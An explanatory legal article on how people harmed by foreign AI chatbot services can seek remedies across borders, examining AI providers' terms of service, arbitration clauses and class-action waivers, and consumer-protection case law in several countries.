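# Cross-border access to remedies for individuals harmed by foreign AI services

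## Who is harmed, what a remedy is, and the steps to obtaining one

Cross-border access to remedies concerns what a person can obtain when an AI service run by a company in another country causes them loss. This situation is now common. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI governance in 135 countries, reports that ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the San Francisco company OpenAI, had an estimated one billion weekly users in early 2026. The United States has about a third of a billion inhabitants, so most of those users live elsewhere. If the service wrongly takes someone's money or attributes an invented crime to them, that person and the company are usually subject to different laws and courts.

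The provider is the company that offers the AI service, and a deployer is a local business that builds the service into its own product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the local firm's responsibility may be fairly clear, while the American company's remains legally unsettled. Someone who deals directly with a foreign provider has no local deployer from which to seek a remedy.

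### What counts as a remedy

A remedy is what the law or a company gives a harmed person: money, a refund, a correction, the deletion of data, or an order to stop. Some official definitions are narrower than this and others are wider. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted a recommendation on consumer disputes in 2007 that limits "redress" to compensation for economic harm, which it defines as actual monetary loss. This excludes the harm from a false statement that ruins a person's reputation without costing them money. The compensation can be a payment, or conduct that restores the consumer's position, such as exchanging the goods or cancelling the contract. The commentary on the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which appears in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25*, uses a wider definition that also includes apologies, guarantees of non-repetition,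 and fines, even if the victim receives none of the money.

A remedy can consist of access to personal data and a promise about future AI training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) closed one complaint after the company gave the complainant the personal data they wanted. The company also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train its AI models on content from their account.

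Accountability differs from remedy. A company is accountable when somebody with authority can make it answer for its conduct, but this may not help the victim. In November 2024 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) recounts that the Garante had found, among other violations, that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Even if the fine had stood, the Italians whose data OpenAI had used would have received nothing from it, because fines of this sort generally go to public authorities. Accountability can also lead to a remedy. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can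 sue a company and pass refunds to the customers it injured.

Prevention, finally, keeps harm from happening. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes it from three responses for people who have already suffered AI harm: recourse halts the harm, repair returns the person to their earlier position, and reparation compensates them. In practice, one measure can serve several of these purposes. When the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI responded within weeks with a privacy notice, an age-verification system and a way to opt out of training. An age check protects children in the future. Existing users could also use the opt-out immediately, though it did not undo past training.

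### The case that AI rules neglect redress

Pi and Proctor argue that lawmakers have put most of their effort into prevention. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which treats AI much as older laws treat dangerous products: a high-risk system must meet requirements on matters such as data and human oversight before it enters the market. A system that meets them all can still injure someone, and the Commission's 2021 draft contained no complaint procedure for that person. Later drafts added Article 85, under which anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. Pi and Proctor welcome both as significant progress. But a complaint and an explanation are at most the beginning of a remedy, and neither compensates the injured person. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would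 have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach had caused the damage. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025 for lack of agreement.

The complaint predates the AI Act. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a white paper titled *AI's Redress Problem* in 2022, as reported in The Star's *White paper offers ethics advice for use of AI in the US* (2022). Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that many sets of AI principles have no provision for remedy, and that "accountability" in them often means audits or impact assessments. Most important for cross-border cases, Tran adds that even the scholars and legislators who discuss liability mostly do so within one country's law.

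Adams and colleagues looked for government frameworks on seventeen AI topics, using evidence up to September 2025. They found frameworks on redress and remedy in 43% of countries, compared with 58% for transparency, 51% for safety and security and 49% for impact assessments. Only 24% of countries had a government initiative on redress under way. Redress trails the main preventive topics, but it ranks ninth of the seventeen, well ahead of labour protection (29%) and environmental impact (27%), so calling it neglected in government frameworks is a little strong. Frameworks on redress were much more common in Europe (78% of countries) than in South and Central America (21%).

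Outcomes after actual incidents look worse. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded what followed 1,060 incidents from a public database. The responsible party issued a statement in 51% of them. Some remedy followed in 15%, but that category includes fines, prosecutions and dismissals, and only 65 incidents (6%) involved compensation. These percentages are rough, because a language model did most of the classifying (it agreed with human coders 87% of the time on the type of action) and the database draws mainly on news reports. Newspapers don't report small harms or small remedies, such as a refunded subscription, so the count must miss many of both.

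Much of the law that helps an injured person does not mention AI. Contract, consumer, negligence and defamation law all predate chatbots, and a country with no AI framework may still have a good rule about wrongful charges. In *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) doubt that these older laws are enough. They attribute the problem to a model of law built on individual claimants and financial redress, and think that regulators who copy it for new technologies will produce inadequate remedies. They may well be right about what lawmakers should build, but someone who has already lost money has to use the law that exists now.

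### Who claims, and how much is at stake

A user with a contract has accepted the provider's terms, typically by clicking a button. The contract gives the user a legal basis to sue, but it may also limit where and how they can do so.

An AI service's output can harm people who have never used the service or agreed to its terms. Tran cites an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim never went ahead.

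Some people are harmed by another user of an AI service. Xiao and colleagues describe a Massachusetts man whom police arrested for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images of a victim and to impersonate her through chatbots. The other user is the obvious wrongdoer in such a case, and a victim who wants the provider to pay has to show why it should also be held responsible. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, raise that question in its most serious form.

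In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, affected users started legal action in 84 cases and affected non-users in 27. Non-users may face obstacles to taking legal action, or AI services may simply harm more users than non-users, but we can't tell which from these figures.

The size of the loss matters as much as the type of claimant. A small harm is a loss too small for one person to recover at a profit, such as a wrongly charged monthly fee. A grave harm is a death, a serious injury or the destruction of a livelihood. For example, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character AI for negligence after her son's suicide. The damages at stake in such a case can justify years of a lawyer's work. Medium harms lie between these and are worth pursuing only if the procedure is cheap. For example, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions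 had damaged his reputation, and a few days of legal work could cost that much.

These boundaries depend on procedure as well as on the loss. A $500 loss is a small harm if the person must pay for a lawyer to sue, but perhaps a medium one if a simplified court charges a modest fee. The amount of money lost also doesn't measure how bad a harm is to experience.

### Two invented claimants

It helps to apply each rule to the same example. Suppose a subscriber in Seoul pays an American company for a chatbot, cancels, and finds that the company has charged her card another $20. She has a contract with the company, her loss is small and known exactly, and she wants the money back.

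Suppose a man in Lyon has never used the chatbot, but an acquaintance types in his name and the chatbot invents a criminal record for him. He has no contract with the provider. He may not be able to show that he has lost money, although an employer who read the answer might well turn him down. He wants the provider to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, and he would like compensation.

His predicament resembles that of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer also included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation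 (GDPR), the European privacy law that requires personal data to be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine, but did not ask for compensation. Unlike the man in Lyon, Holmen was a user himself, but a claim about inaccurate data does not depend on a contract.

### The steps to a remedy

Many disputes end with an email and a refund, and the OECD recommends that consumers and businesses try this first. If the company refuses or does not reply, the claimant must establish five things, and failing to establish any one of them can end the claim.

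The claimant must first have suffered a wrong that the law recognises. Charging a customer after cancellation is a breach of contract almost anywhere, but other losses are less certain to qualify. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) interprets India's Consumer Protection Act as covering a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. However, the Act excludes services provided free of charge, so a person who relied on the free version of the same chatbot may have no claim. The claimant must also prove the wrong, and the company usually holds the evidence. Pi and Proctor cite the case of teachers in Houston whose schools rated them with an algorithm that its developer refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. The teachers eventually won in federal court on civil-rights grounds.

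Applicable law is the question of which country's law decides whether there was a wrong. It is separate from jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats the distinction as the starting point for any competent legal analysis. For example, a French court may have jurisdiction over an American company and still have to decide part of the dispute under Californian law. American courts that have jurisdiction can also decline a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear, under a doctrine called forum non conveniens, whereas courts in the EU generally cannot.

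So the claimant needs a court or public body with power over the company. The Italian fine failed because the regulator, the Garante, no longer had that power. Ireland's DPC had become OpenAI's lead supervisor under the GDPR in February 2024 because of OpenAI's new Irish company. The Garante finished its decision nine months later, and the Court of Rome held that authority over the case had by then passed to the DPC, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. The DPC had also become the lead authority for Holmen's complaint by the end of June 2025, although noyb had filed it in Oslo and named the San Francisco company as respondent. In November 2026, twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

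The contract must allow the person to seek a remedy. Terms of service can specify which courts hear disputes, send disputes to a private arbitrator, forbid users from combining their claims, or choose the applicable law. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of several generative AI services and found that every provider except the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted that the consumer's local law applied. DeepSeek's terms named only Chinese law, wherever the user lived. The Seoul subscriber's problem arises at this step. The man in Lyon never accepted any terms, which helps him at this step.

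Under the OECD's principle, a procedure should not cost consumers more than is proportionate to the value of the claim, and ideally they should not need a lawyer. For a $20 claim, the procedure can involve little more than filling in a form. An organization can also represent the person, as noyb did for Holmen.

The last step is to obtain a decision that can be enforced. A court's order has force only in its own territory, so if the company keeps its money and staff elsewhere, the winner must ask a court there to give effect to the judgment, which is called recognition and enforcement. The OECD's recommendation notes that foreign courts may enforce an award of money more readily than other kinds of order. This is a problem for the man in Lyon, who mainly wants the chatbot to stop. He is better placed if the provider has a company in the EU, as OpenAI has had since it moved its European services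 to OpenAI Ireland Limited, a change that ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported at the time. The subscriber in Seoul would have an award of money, which is easier to enforce, but it would be for $20, and if the company had no assets in South Korea, she would have to go to an American court to collect it.

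## Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers in AI terms of service

OpenAI's consumer contract for most of the world contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver, which stops users from combining their claims. Its contract for Europe contains neither, so people with the same complaint about ChatGPT can have very different options for seeking a remedy.

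### OpenAI's two consumer contracts

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Either party can take an unresolved dispute to the user's local courts, and the law of the user's country governs the contract. The terms set no fixed limit on the damages consumers can recover. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of contract caused or that were reasonably foreseeable.

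Some European residents have weaker protection. People in the UK contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company, whereas those in the EEA and Switzerland contract with OpenAI Ireland. A British user who wins in a UK court may therefore have to enforce the judgment in the United States. Commercial users also lose the benefit of local law and courts under an addendum. On its wording, a freelance translator in Lyon who uses ChatGPT for client work has agreed to Californian law, the courts of San Francisco and a cap on damages.

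For everyone else, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and are governed by Californian law. Disputes go to arbitration through National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private American company, and users can claim only as individuals. OpenAI's total liability is capped at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, which is $240 for someone who pays $20 a month. The contract also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data.

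OpenAI has no separate terms of use for South Koreans. Its worldwide terms make exceptions only for residents of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, so a subscriber in Seoul is subject to Californian law and arbitration. South Koreans do have their own privacy provisions. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* refers them to a Korea addendum, and Digital Today reports that the company added provisions for Korean users on 1 April 2026, a day before a deadline under Korean privacy law.

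*Terms of (Ab)Use* found that OpenAI accepts the consumer's local law, which accurately describes its European contract. Its worldwide contract makes exceptions for local law only on particular points. It allows refunds where the law requires them, preserves mandatory cancellation rights, and applies the liability cap only as far as the user's country permits. The arbitration clause has no such exception.

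### How a claim would proceed

A new OpenAI user can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of creating an account. ConductAtlas' *30-Day Opt Out Right from Arbitration*, a record on a site that tracks terms of service, reports the same kind of clause on 211 of 352 platforms. Users get another 30 days to opt out each time OpenAI updates its arbitration terms, but a user who opts out of an update stays bound by the last version they agreed to.

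Opting out of arbitration helps foreign users less than it helps Americans. The class-action waiver is in a separate paragraph from the arbitration clause, and another term requires all disputes outside arbitration to go to court in San Francisco. A Korean user who opts out would therefore have to sue in California instead of attending a hearing by video, unless a Korean court disregards that term.

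A user who has not opted out starts by completing OpenAI's online form, *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. The two sides then have 60 days to settle, and each must attend a settlement conference if the other requests one. The legal deadline for making a claim pauses during this period. After that, either side can start arbitration with NAM.

A single arbitrator, either a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, hears the case by video if possible. If the arbitrator decides the parties should meet in person, the hearing can take place in "the county where you reside", in a place both sides accept, or wherever the arbitrator chooses. The courts of San Francisco, rather than the arbitrator, decide whether the arbitration clause is enforceable and whether the class-action waiver is valid.

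OpenAI promises not to seek its legal costs from the user unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. It does not promise to pay the user's filing fee, which depends on NAM's rules. For comparison, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a larger provider, charged consumers about $225 to file in 2025, eleven times the Seoul subscriber's loss.

The most useful provision for her may be the exception that allows individual claims in small-claims court without the informal stage or arbitration. The contract does not specify which small-claims courts qualify. She could argue that a Korean court's small-claims procedure qualifies, and OpenAI could respond that the clause naming San Francisco still applies.

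If the same or similar lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one set of fees and one hearing, so 1,000 claims would generate 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000.

Under the last provision of OpenAI's dispute section, the whole section becomes unenforceable if a court strikes out part of it and the result would allow a class action or class arbitration. OpenAI probably included this provision because a company can appeal a judge's decision in a class action but has very few grounds for challenging an arbitrator's. A foreign court that allows a class action despite the waiver may therefore also remove the arbitration clause. The term naming the San Francisco courts would survive because it is elsewhere in the contract.

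### Other providers

Several of OpenAI's competitors prefer courts to arbitration. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) govern Grok, a chatbot originally made by Elon Musk's xAI. They send disputes to a court in Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas, unless the law of the user's country prohibits this, and they require arbitration only if the court clause is unenforceable. A foreign consumer who persuades a judge at home to set aside the court clause may therefore face an arbitration clause instead.

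People who use Grok inside the social network X have a different contract. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's 2026 terms cap its liability at $100 per dispute and give users one year to bring federal claims and two years to bring state claims.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for the chatbot Claude, cap liability at the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Unlike OpenAI's, they also exclude direct damages as far as the law allows. Residents of South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and Taiwan have seven days to cancel a new subscription, but the terms list no other rights for them. It is less clear whether a dispute with Anthropic would go to court or arbitration. One ConductAtlas record describes the San Francisco courts as having exclusive jurisdiction, while another quotes an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver.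 The two records may reflect different versions of the terms.

| Service | Company | Law | Where disputes go | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the EEA, Switzerland and UK | OpenAI Ireland (in the UK, OpenAI OpCo) | User's country | User's local courts | No fixed cap for consumers |
| ChatGPT elsewhere | OpenAI OpCo | California | NAM arbitration, or small-claims court | $100 or 12 months' payments |
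| Grok | SpaceX Super Intelligence | Texas | Texas courts; arbitration if that clause fails | Excludes indirect losses, including reputational harm |
| Grok on X | X | Texas | Tarrant County courts | $100 per dispute |
| Claude | Anthropic | California | San Francisco courts or arbitration (records conflict) | $100 or 6 months' payments |

Other companies' terms change often and differ widely. Google's 2024 general terms sent disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and contained no arbitration clause. Meta's general terms at that time let consumers outside the United States sue at home under their own law. Microsoft's 2023 services agreement gave South Korean residents a contract with its Korean subsidiary under Korean law, but limited damages to one month's fee, or $10 for a free service.

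Liability caps of $100 matter most when the harm is grave, since a small loss such as a $20 overcharge falls well below them. In September 2025 an American mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration over harm to her son. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. The company denied claiming that this limit applied to her case.

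### Whether the user agreed

These terms bind only people who have accepted them, and some ChatGPT users may not have. Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article from an American law firm, explains that Californian courts look for notice of the terms and some act that shows agreement. Courts are most likely to enforce terms that the user had to scroll through before clicking a button, and least likely to enforce terms that sit behind a link at the foot of a page.

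A proposed class action filed against OpenAI on 5 May 2026 alleges that the company let third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff estimates that the class has millions of members, and the law allows $5,000 per violation. If OpenAI's terms bind the plaintiff, the case becomes a single confidential arbitration. ChatGPT's homepage tells visitors that by sending a message they agree to the terms, which are behind a link. A law firm's article on the case points out that someone could type a question and send it without noticing that statement.

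The subscriber in Seoul would struggle with this argument, because she created an account and entered her card details.

A company may invoke an arbitration clause in a contract to which it is not a party. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had bullied OpenAI into a cloud-computing deal. According to *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025), Microsoft replied that the subscribers were trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms.

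### Why American courts usually enforce them

OpenAI's contract invokes the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements except on grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud.

In the leading consumer case, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion joined a class action in California after AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. California courts often refused to enforce class-action waivers in standard consumer contracts if the sums were small and the company had allegedly cheated many people on purpose. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode this rule. The majority reasoned that class procedures would make arbitration slower, more expensive and more formal, and so defeat its purpose.

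AT&T's clause was unusually generous, which helped the company's argument. AT&T paid the arbitration costs for non-frivolous claims, and a customer who won more than its last offer would receive at least $7,500 and double legal fees. Justice Breyer still asked in his dissent what rational lawyer would take a case worth $30.22. OpenAI's terms offer no such bonus, so a lawyer would have even less reason to take a small claim against the company.

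In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class-action waiver even though the merchants who had signed it showed that the expert evidence for one claim would cost far more than any of them could recover. American courts can still strike down a clause as unconscionable, meaning that one side imposed it unfairly and its terms are too one-sided. But a foreign consumer who argues that the loss is too small to justify an individual claim will have difficulty defeating such a waiver in an American court.

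### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the consumer did not negotiate is not binding on them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the business and the consumer, to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that hinder legal action by forcing consumers into certain kinds of arbitration. The list is only indicative, so a judge still has to assess each clause.

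In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish mobile-phone customer took part in an arbitration and lost, without objecting that the arbitration clause was unfair. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court reviewing the award must still annul it if the clause was unfair.

The UK kept similar rules after it left the EU and has a stricter one for small sums. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. If OpenAI used its worldwide contract in London, a subscriber there disputing a $20 charge could ignore the arbitration clause without having to argue that it was unfair.

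English judges also examine such clauses themselves. Amir Soleymani, a collector in Liverpool, bid $650,000 in an auction on Nifty Gateway, an American marketplace for digital art, and then disputed that he owed the money. The terms required arbitration in New York, and Nifty began proceedings there. In *Soleymani v. Nifty Gateway* (2022), the Court of Appeal decided that an English court should hold a trial on whether the clause bound him. The decision established that a British consumer need not leave the question of whether such a clause is fair to a foreign arbitrator, although the court did not rule that this one was unfair.

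In *Payward v. Chechetkin* (2023), the High Court in London refused to enforce an arbitration award against Maxim Chechetkin, who had lost about £600,000 trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. A Californian arbitrator had ruled for Payward, the company behind Kraken. The judge held that the arbitration clause was unfair and that enforcement would conflict with public policy because the arbitrator had not applied British consumer and financial law. Payward could still rely on the award in countries with different rules, but Chechetkin lived in Britain.

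OpenAI's European contract looks like a response to laws of this kind, since it omits the clauses European courts are most likely to reject.

### Canada, Australia and Japan

The other three countries also protect consumers, yet their residents receive OpenAI's worldwide contract. The company loses little by including a clause that a local court might refuse to enforce, because few people will challenge it in court and others may drop their claims after reading it.

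In Canada's best-known case, *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an arbitration clause was unconscionable and therefore invalid. David Heller delivered food for Uber in Toronto under a contract that required arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting an arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year.

A cheaper arbitration procedure may pass the same test. In *Difederico v. Amazon* (2023), the Federal Court of Appeal sent a Canadian shopper's proposed competition-law class action to arbitration. Amazon's terms reimbursed the fees on small claims and allowed hearings by telephone. OpenAI's procedure, with its video hearings, is closer to Amazon's than to Uber's. OpenAI's terms don't address filing fees, which is a weakness, but a much smaller one than Uber's US$14,500 fee.

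Consumer-protection statutes in Ontario and Quebec let consumers go to court despite an arbitration clause. A ChatGPT subscriber in Toronto may therefore have a simpler argument than Heller had, if the statute covers the claim.

Australia's leading case, *Karpik v. Carnival* (2023), concerned a class-action waiver without an arbitration clause. After COVID-19 spread aboard the cruise ship *Ruby Princess* in March 2020, passengers brought a class action in Australia. Nearly 700 of them had booked on American terms, which included a waiver. The High Court of Australia considered the contract of one of them, a Canadian who had booked from Canada. It held that Australia's law on unfair contract terms applied even to his contract, because the company carried on business in Australia, and that the waiver was unfair and void.

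*Karpik* leaves open how an Australian court would treat arbitration on its own. In *Dialogue Consulting v. Instagram* (2020), a federal judge found that Instagram's arbitration agreement was not unfair to a business user, although Instagram had lost the right to rely on it by the way it conducted the lawsuit. The class-action waiver matters more in OpenAI's terms because, if an Australian court struck it out so that a class action could go ahead, the terms would also void the dispute section, including the arbitration clause.

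A supplementary provision of Japan's Arbitration Act lets a consumer cancel an agreement to arbitrate future disputes with a business without giving a reason, so the consumer does not have to argue that the agreement is unfair. If the business starts an arbitration and the consumer does not appear at the oral hearing, the law treats the absence as a cancellation. But consumers lose the right to cancel if they start the arbitration themselves. A subscriber in Tokyo who follows OpenAI's procedure and files with NAM would therefore lose that right.

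Japan's Consumer Contract Act may affect the cap too. Since June 2023 it has voided clauses that partly limit a company's liability for negligence unless they make clear that the limit covers only ordinary, not gross, negligence. Legislators were targeting vague reservations such as "to the extent permitted by law", which is almost exactly the phrase in OpenAI's cap.

### What the companies gain, and what consumers lose

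The companies argue that arbitration is cheap, quick and possible from anywhere. This argument has some merit for foreign users. Attending a hearing by video from Seoul is far easier than attending a trial in San Francisco, and an arbitrator can hear a case without the formal procedures of an American court.

A 2020 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, compared arbitrations and lawsuits that consumers brought in the United States. Consumers won about 44% of the arbitrations that reached a decision and about 30% of the lawsuits. The arbitrations took about ten months on average, and the lawsuits about fourteen.

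These figures cover only people who filed, and very few people do. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency, published a study of arbitration in consumer finance, a sector with tens of millions of customers. It found about 600 individual cases a year at the AAA across six kinds of product, including credit cards and payday loans, and only about 25 a year involved consumers claiming $1,000 or less. Among the 1,060 cases filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators awarded consumers relief on their own claims in 32, for a total of $172,433. Many of the other cases settled or ended without a known result, so more than 32 consumers may have received something.

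Class settlements reached far more people than arbitration did. The Bureau counted at least 34 million consumers who received or were due $1.1 billion from settlements over five years, or about $32 each. Defenders of arbitration reply that lawyers take a large share and that many class members never claim their money. They are right about the second point, since the median claim rate was 8% in settlements that required people to file a claim. Even at that rate, a class of a million would produce 80,000 claims, while the AAA was receiving 25 low-value consumer claims a year.

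The data are old and come from American finance, and online filing may have made small claims somewhat easier. They also can't show how many disputes ended with a refund because the company preferred to avoid arbitration. But the difference is too large for these limitations to reverse. Individual arbitration does almost nothing for someone who has lost $20, though it may work quite well for someone with a medium or large claim.

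### When thousands file at once

Claimants' lawyers eventually used the clauses against the companies by signing up thousands of clients through online advertising and filing an individual demand for each one, as the contracts required. American arbitration providers charge the company a per-case fee that may exceed the value of the claim.

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, faced about 5,000 individual arbitration demands from its couriers, each of which required the company to pay a $1,900 fee. It refused to pay the total of roughly $9.5 million and asked a court to let it settle through a class action instead. In 2020 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ordered DoorDash to arbitrate and remarked on the irony of a company trying to escape its own arbitration clause. Amazon received about 75,000 demands from owners of its Echo speakers and removed arbitration from its consumer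 terms in 2021.

Other companies rewrote their clauses. In 2021, Ticketmaster, owned by the events company Live Nation, moved its disputes to a new provider, New Era ADR. Under New Era's rules, an arbitrator would first decide a few test cases and then apply the results to the rest. The other claimants would have had no part in the test cases and might not have known what happened in them. No claimant had a right to demand evidence from the company.

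In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that these rules were unconscionable. Its second reason for refusing to enforce Ticketmaster's clause has wider implications. The court held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect this kind of mass procedure, because Congress had individual arbitration in mind when it passed the Act in 1925. *Concepcion* therefore did not make the clause enforceable.

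OpenAI's batches are better for claimants than New Era's test cases. Everyone in a batch is a party to the arbitration and its hearing, and the contract does not bind anyone to a result from another batch. If a court rejects the batching for some claimants, their cases go to individual arbitration. A *Heckman* challenge to OpenAI's terms would probably have to focus on how NAM applies its rules in practice.

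Batching also removes much of the claimants' leverage, since OpenAI would owe only 20 sets of fees for a thousand claims. A Korean subscriber could join a mass filing without travelling if a law firm organised one. But the firm must now expect to recover enough from the claims themselves to justify the work, and $20 per client is very little.

### The subscriber in Seoul

If OpenAI ignores her emails, the subscriber's first formal step is to file the company's dispute form, which is free and starts the 60-day period. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, she can sue in Korea, and the company can object that she agreed to arbitrate. A Korean court must dismiss the suit if the company objects in time and a valid arbitration agreement covers the dispute, so the case depends on whether the agreement is valid.

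South Korea's Act on the Regulation of Terms and Conditions (*약관의 규제에 관한 법률*, 2024) gives her several arguments. A business must provide its terms in Korean, highlight the important ones and explain them. If it fails to explain an important term, it cannot treat that term as part of the contract. The Act also presumes a clause unfair if it is unreasonably unfavourable to customers or if they would hardly have expected it. An agreement to arbitrate in California over a monthly subscription plausibly meets both descriptions.

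Article 14 of the Act comes closest to covering her problem, though it does not mention arbitration. It voids clauses that bar customers from suing, or choose a court for them, if the clauses are unreasonably unfavourable to them. She would argue that a duty to arbitrate is in effect a ban on suing. OpenAI could reply that she still has a usable remedy, because its contract provides a hearing by video and an exception for small claims. On a claim for $20 she has the better argument, because the filing fee alone could exceed her loss. Her argument would be weaker if NAM waived the fee, or if OpenAI conceded that the small-claims exception covers Korean courts.

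OpenAI might also cite Article 15, which allows the government to relax these rules for terms in common international use. The government has done so for industries such as international transport and finance, but a chatbot subscription fits neither. The contract's choice of Californian law is a more serious objection, because the Korean Act helps her only if Korean law protects her despite that choice.

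The Act also voids any limit on damages that lacks a substantial reason, but OpenAI's $240 cap does not affect a $20 claim. If a court removes the unfair terms, the rest of the contract normally stays in force, so she would keep her subscription and her right to the refund.

She is unlikely to need any of this to get $20 back, since a company has little reason to contest such a small sum. Korean subscribers have received smaller refunds without making a claim. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Begins Compensation for 16-Hour ChatGPT Outage... 6.4% Monthly Subscription Refund* reported that OpenAI returned $1.29 of the $20 monthly fee to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in Korea after a 16-hour outage in 2025.

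OpenAI made that payment voluntarily. In the Korean newspaper article *오픈AI·앤트로픽·제미나이, 잇단 장애에도 보상 전무*, 박 (2026) counted 43 outages of at least half an hour at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between June and August 2026. None of the three services promised compensation for outages in its consumer terms, although business customers can negotiate agreements that include it.

Korean regulators can put pressure on the company without her having to sue. The Korea Fair Trade Commission can seek changes to unfair terms and handled 168 such cases in 2024, according to BKL's *KFTC's Recent Enforcement Against Unfair Terms in Standardized Contracts* (2025). Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that OpenAI must also appoint a representative in Korea for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027. She could then complain to someone in her own country,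 regardless of the arbitration clause.

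## When a user can sue at home

A person who has lost money through a foreign AI service can normally sue the company where it is based, which for the best-known providers means the United States. A court in the person's own country can hear the case only if it has jurisdiction over the company, which may have no office there. Courts used to look mainly for a physical presence, such as a branch or an agent who could accept legal papers. But a chatbot company can sell subscriptions to a million people in a country without employing anyone there, so many legal systems now accept jurisdiction if the company directed its business at the country. Broadly, this means that the company set out to win customers there, for example by advertising in the local language or charging in the local currency.

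Many providers' terms contain a forum clause, which names the courts where users must bring disputes, usually in California or Texas. National laws differ on whether such a clause can stop a consumer from suing at home.

### The EU's rule for consumers

The EU's Brussels I Recast Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012) lets a consumer sue at home wherever the trader is based, if the contract meets certain conditions (Articles 17 to 19).

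The claimant must have made the contract as a consumer, for a purpose outside their trade or profession. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) notes that the EU's Court of Justice generally reads this requirement narrowly, although an online poker player who spent hours a day at the game and won large sums still qualified. For services used over years, the Court asks whether the use has become mainly professional. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for private use therefore remains a consumer if they occasionally ask it for help at work, but a freelance translator who bought it for client work would not qualify. People can also lose the protection by appearing to buy for a business, perhaps by signing up in a company's name.

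The trader must do business in the consumer's country or direct its activity there "by any means". The leading judgment on this condition, the Court of Justice's *Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG* (2010), also decided a case about an Austrian hotel. A German guest had booked rooms by email after seeing the hotel's website, disliked the service and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria for about €5,000, and he argued that only German courts could hear the case. The Court held that there must be signs, from before the contract, that the trader was willing to do business with consumers in the country concerned. It is not enough that people there can open the trader's website.

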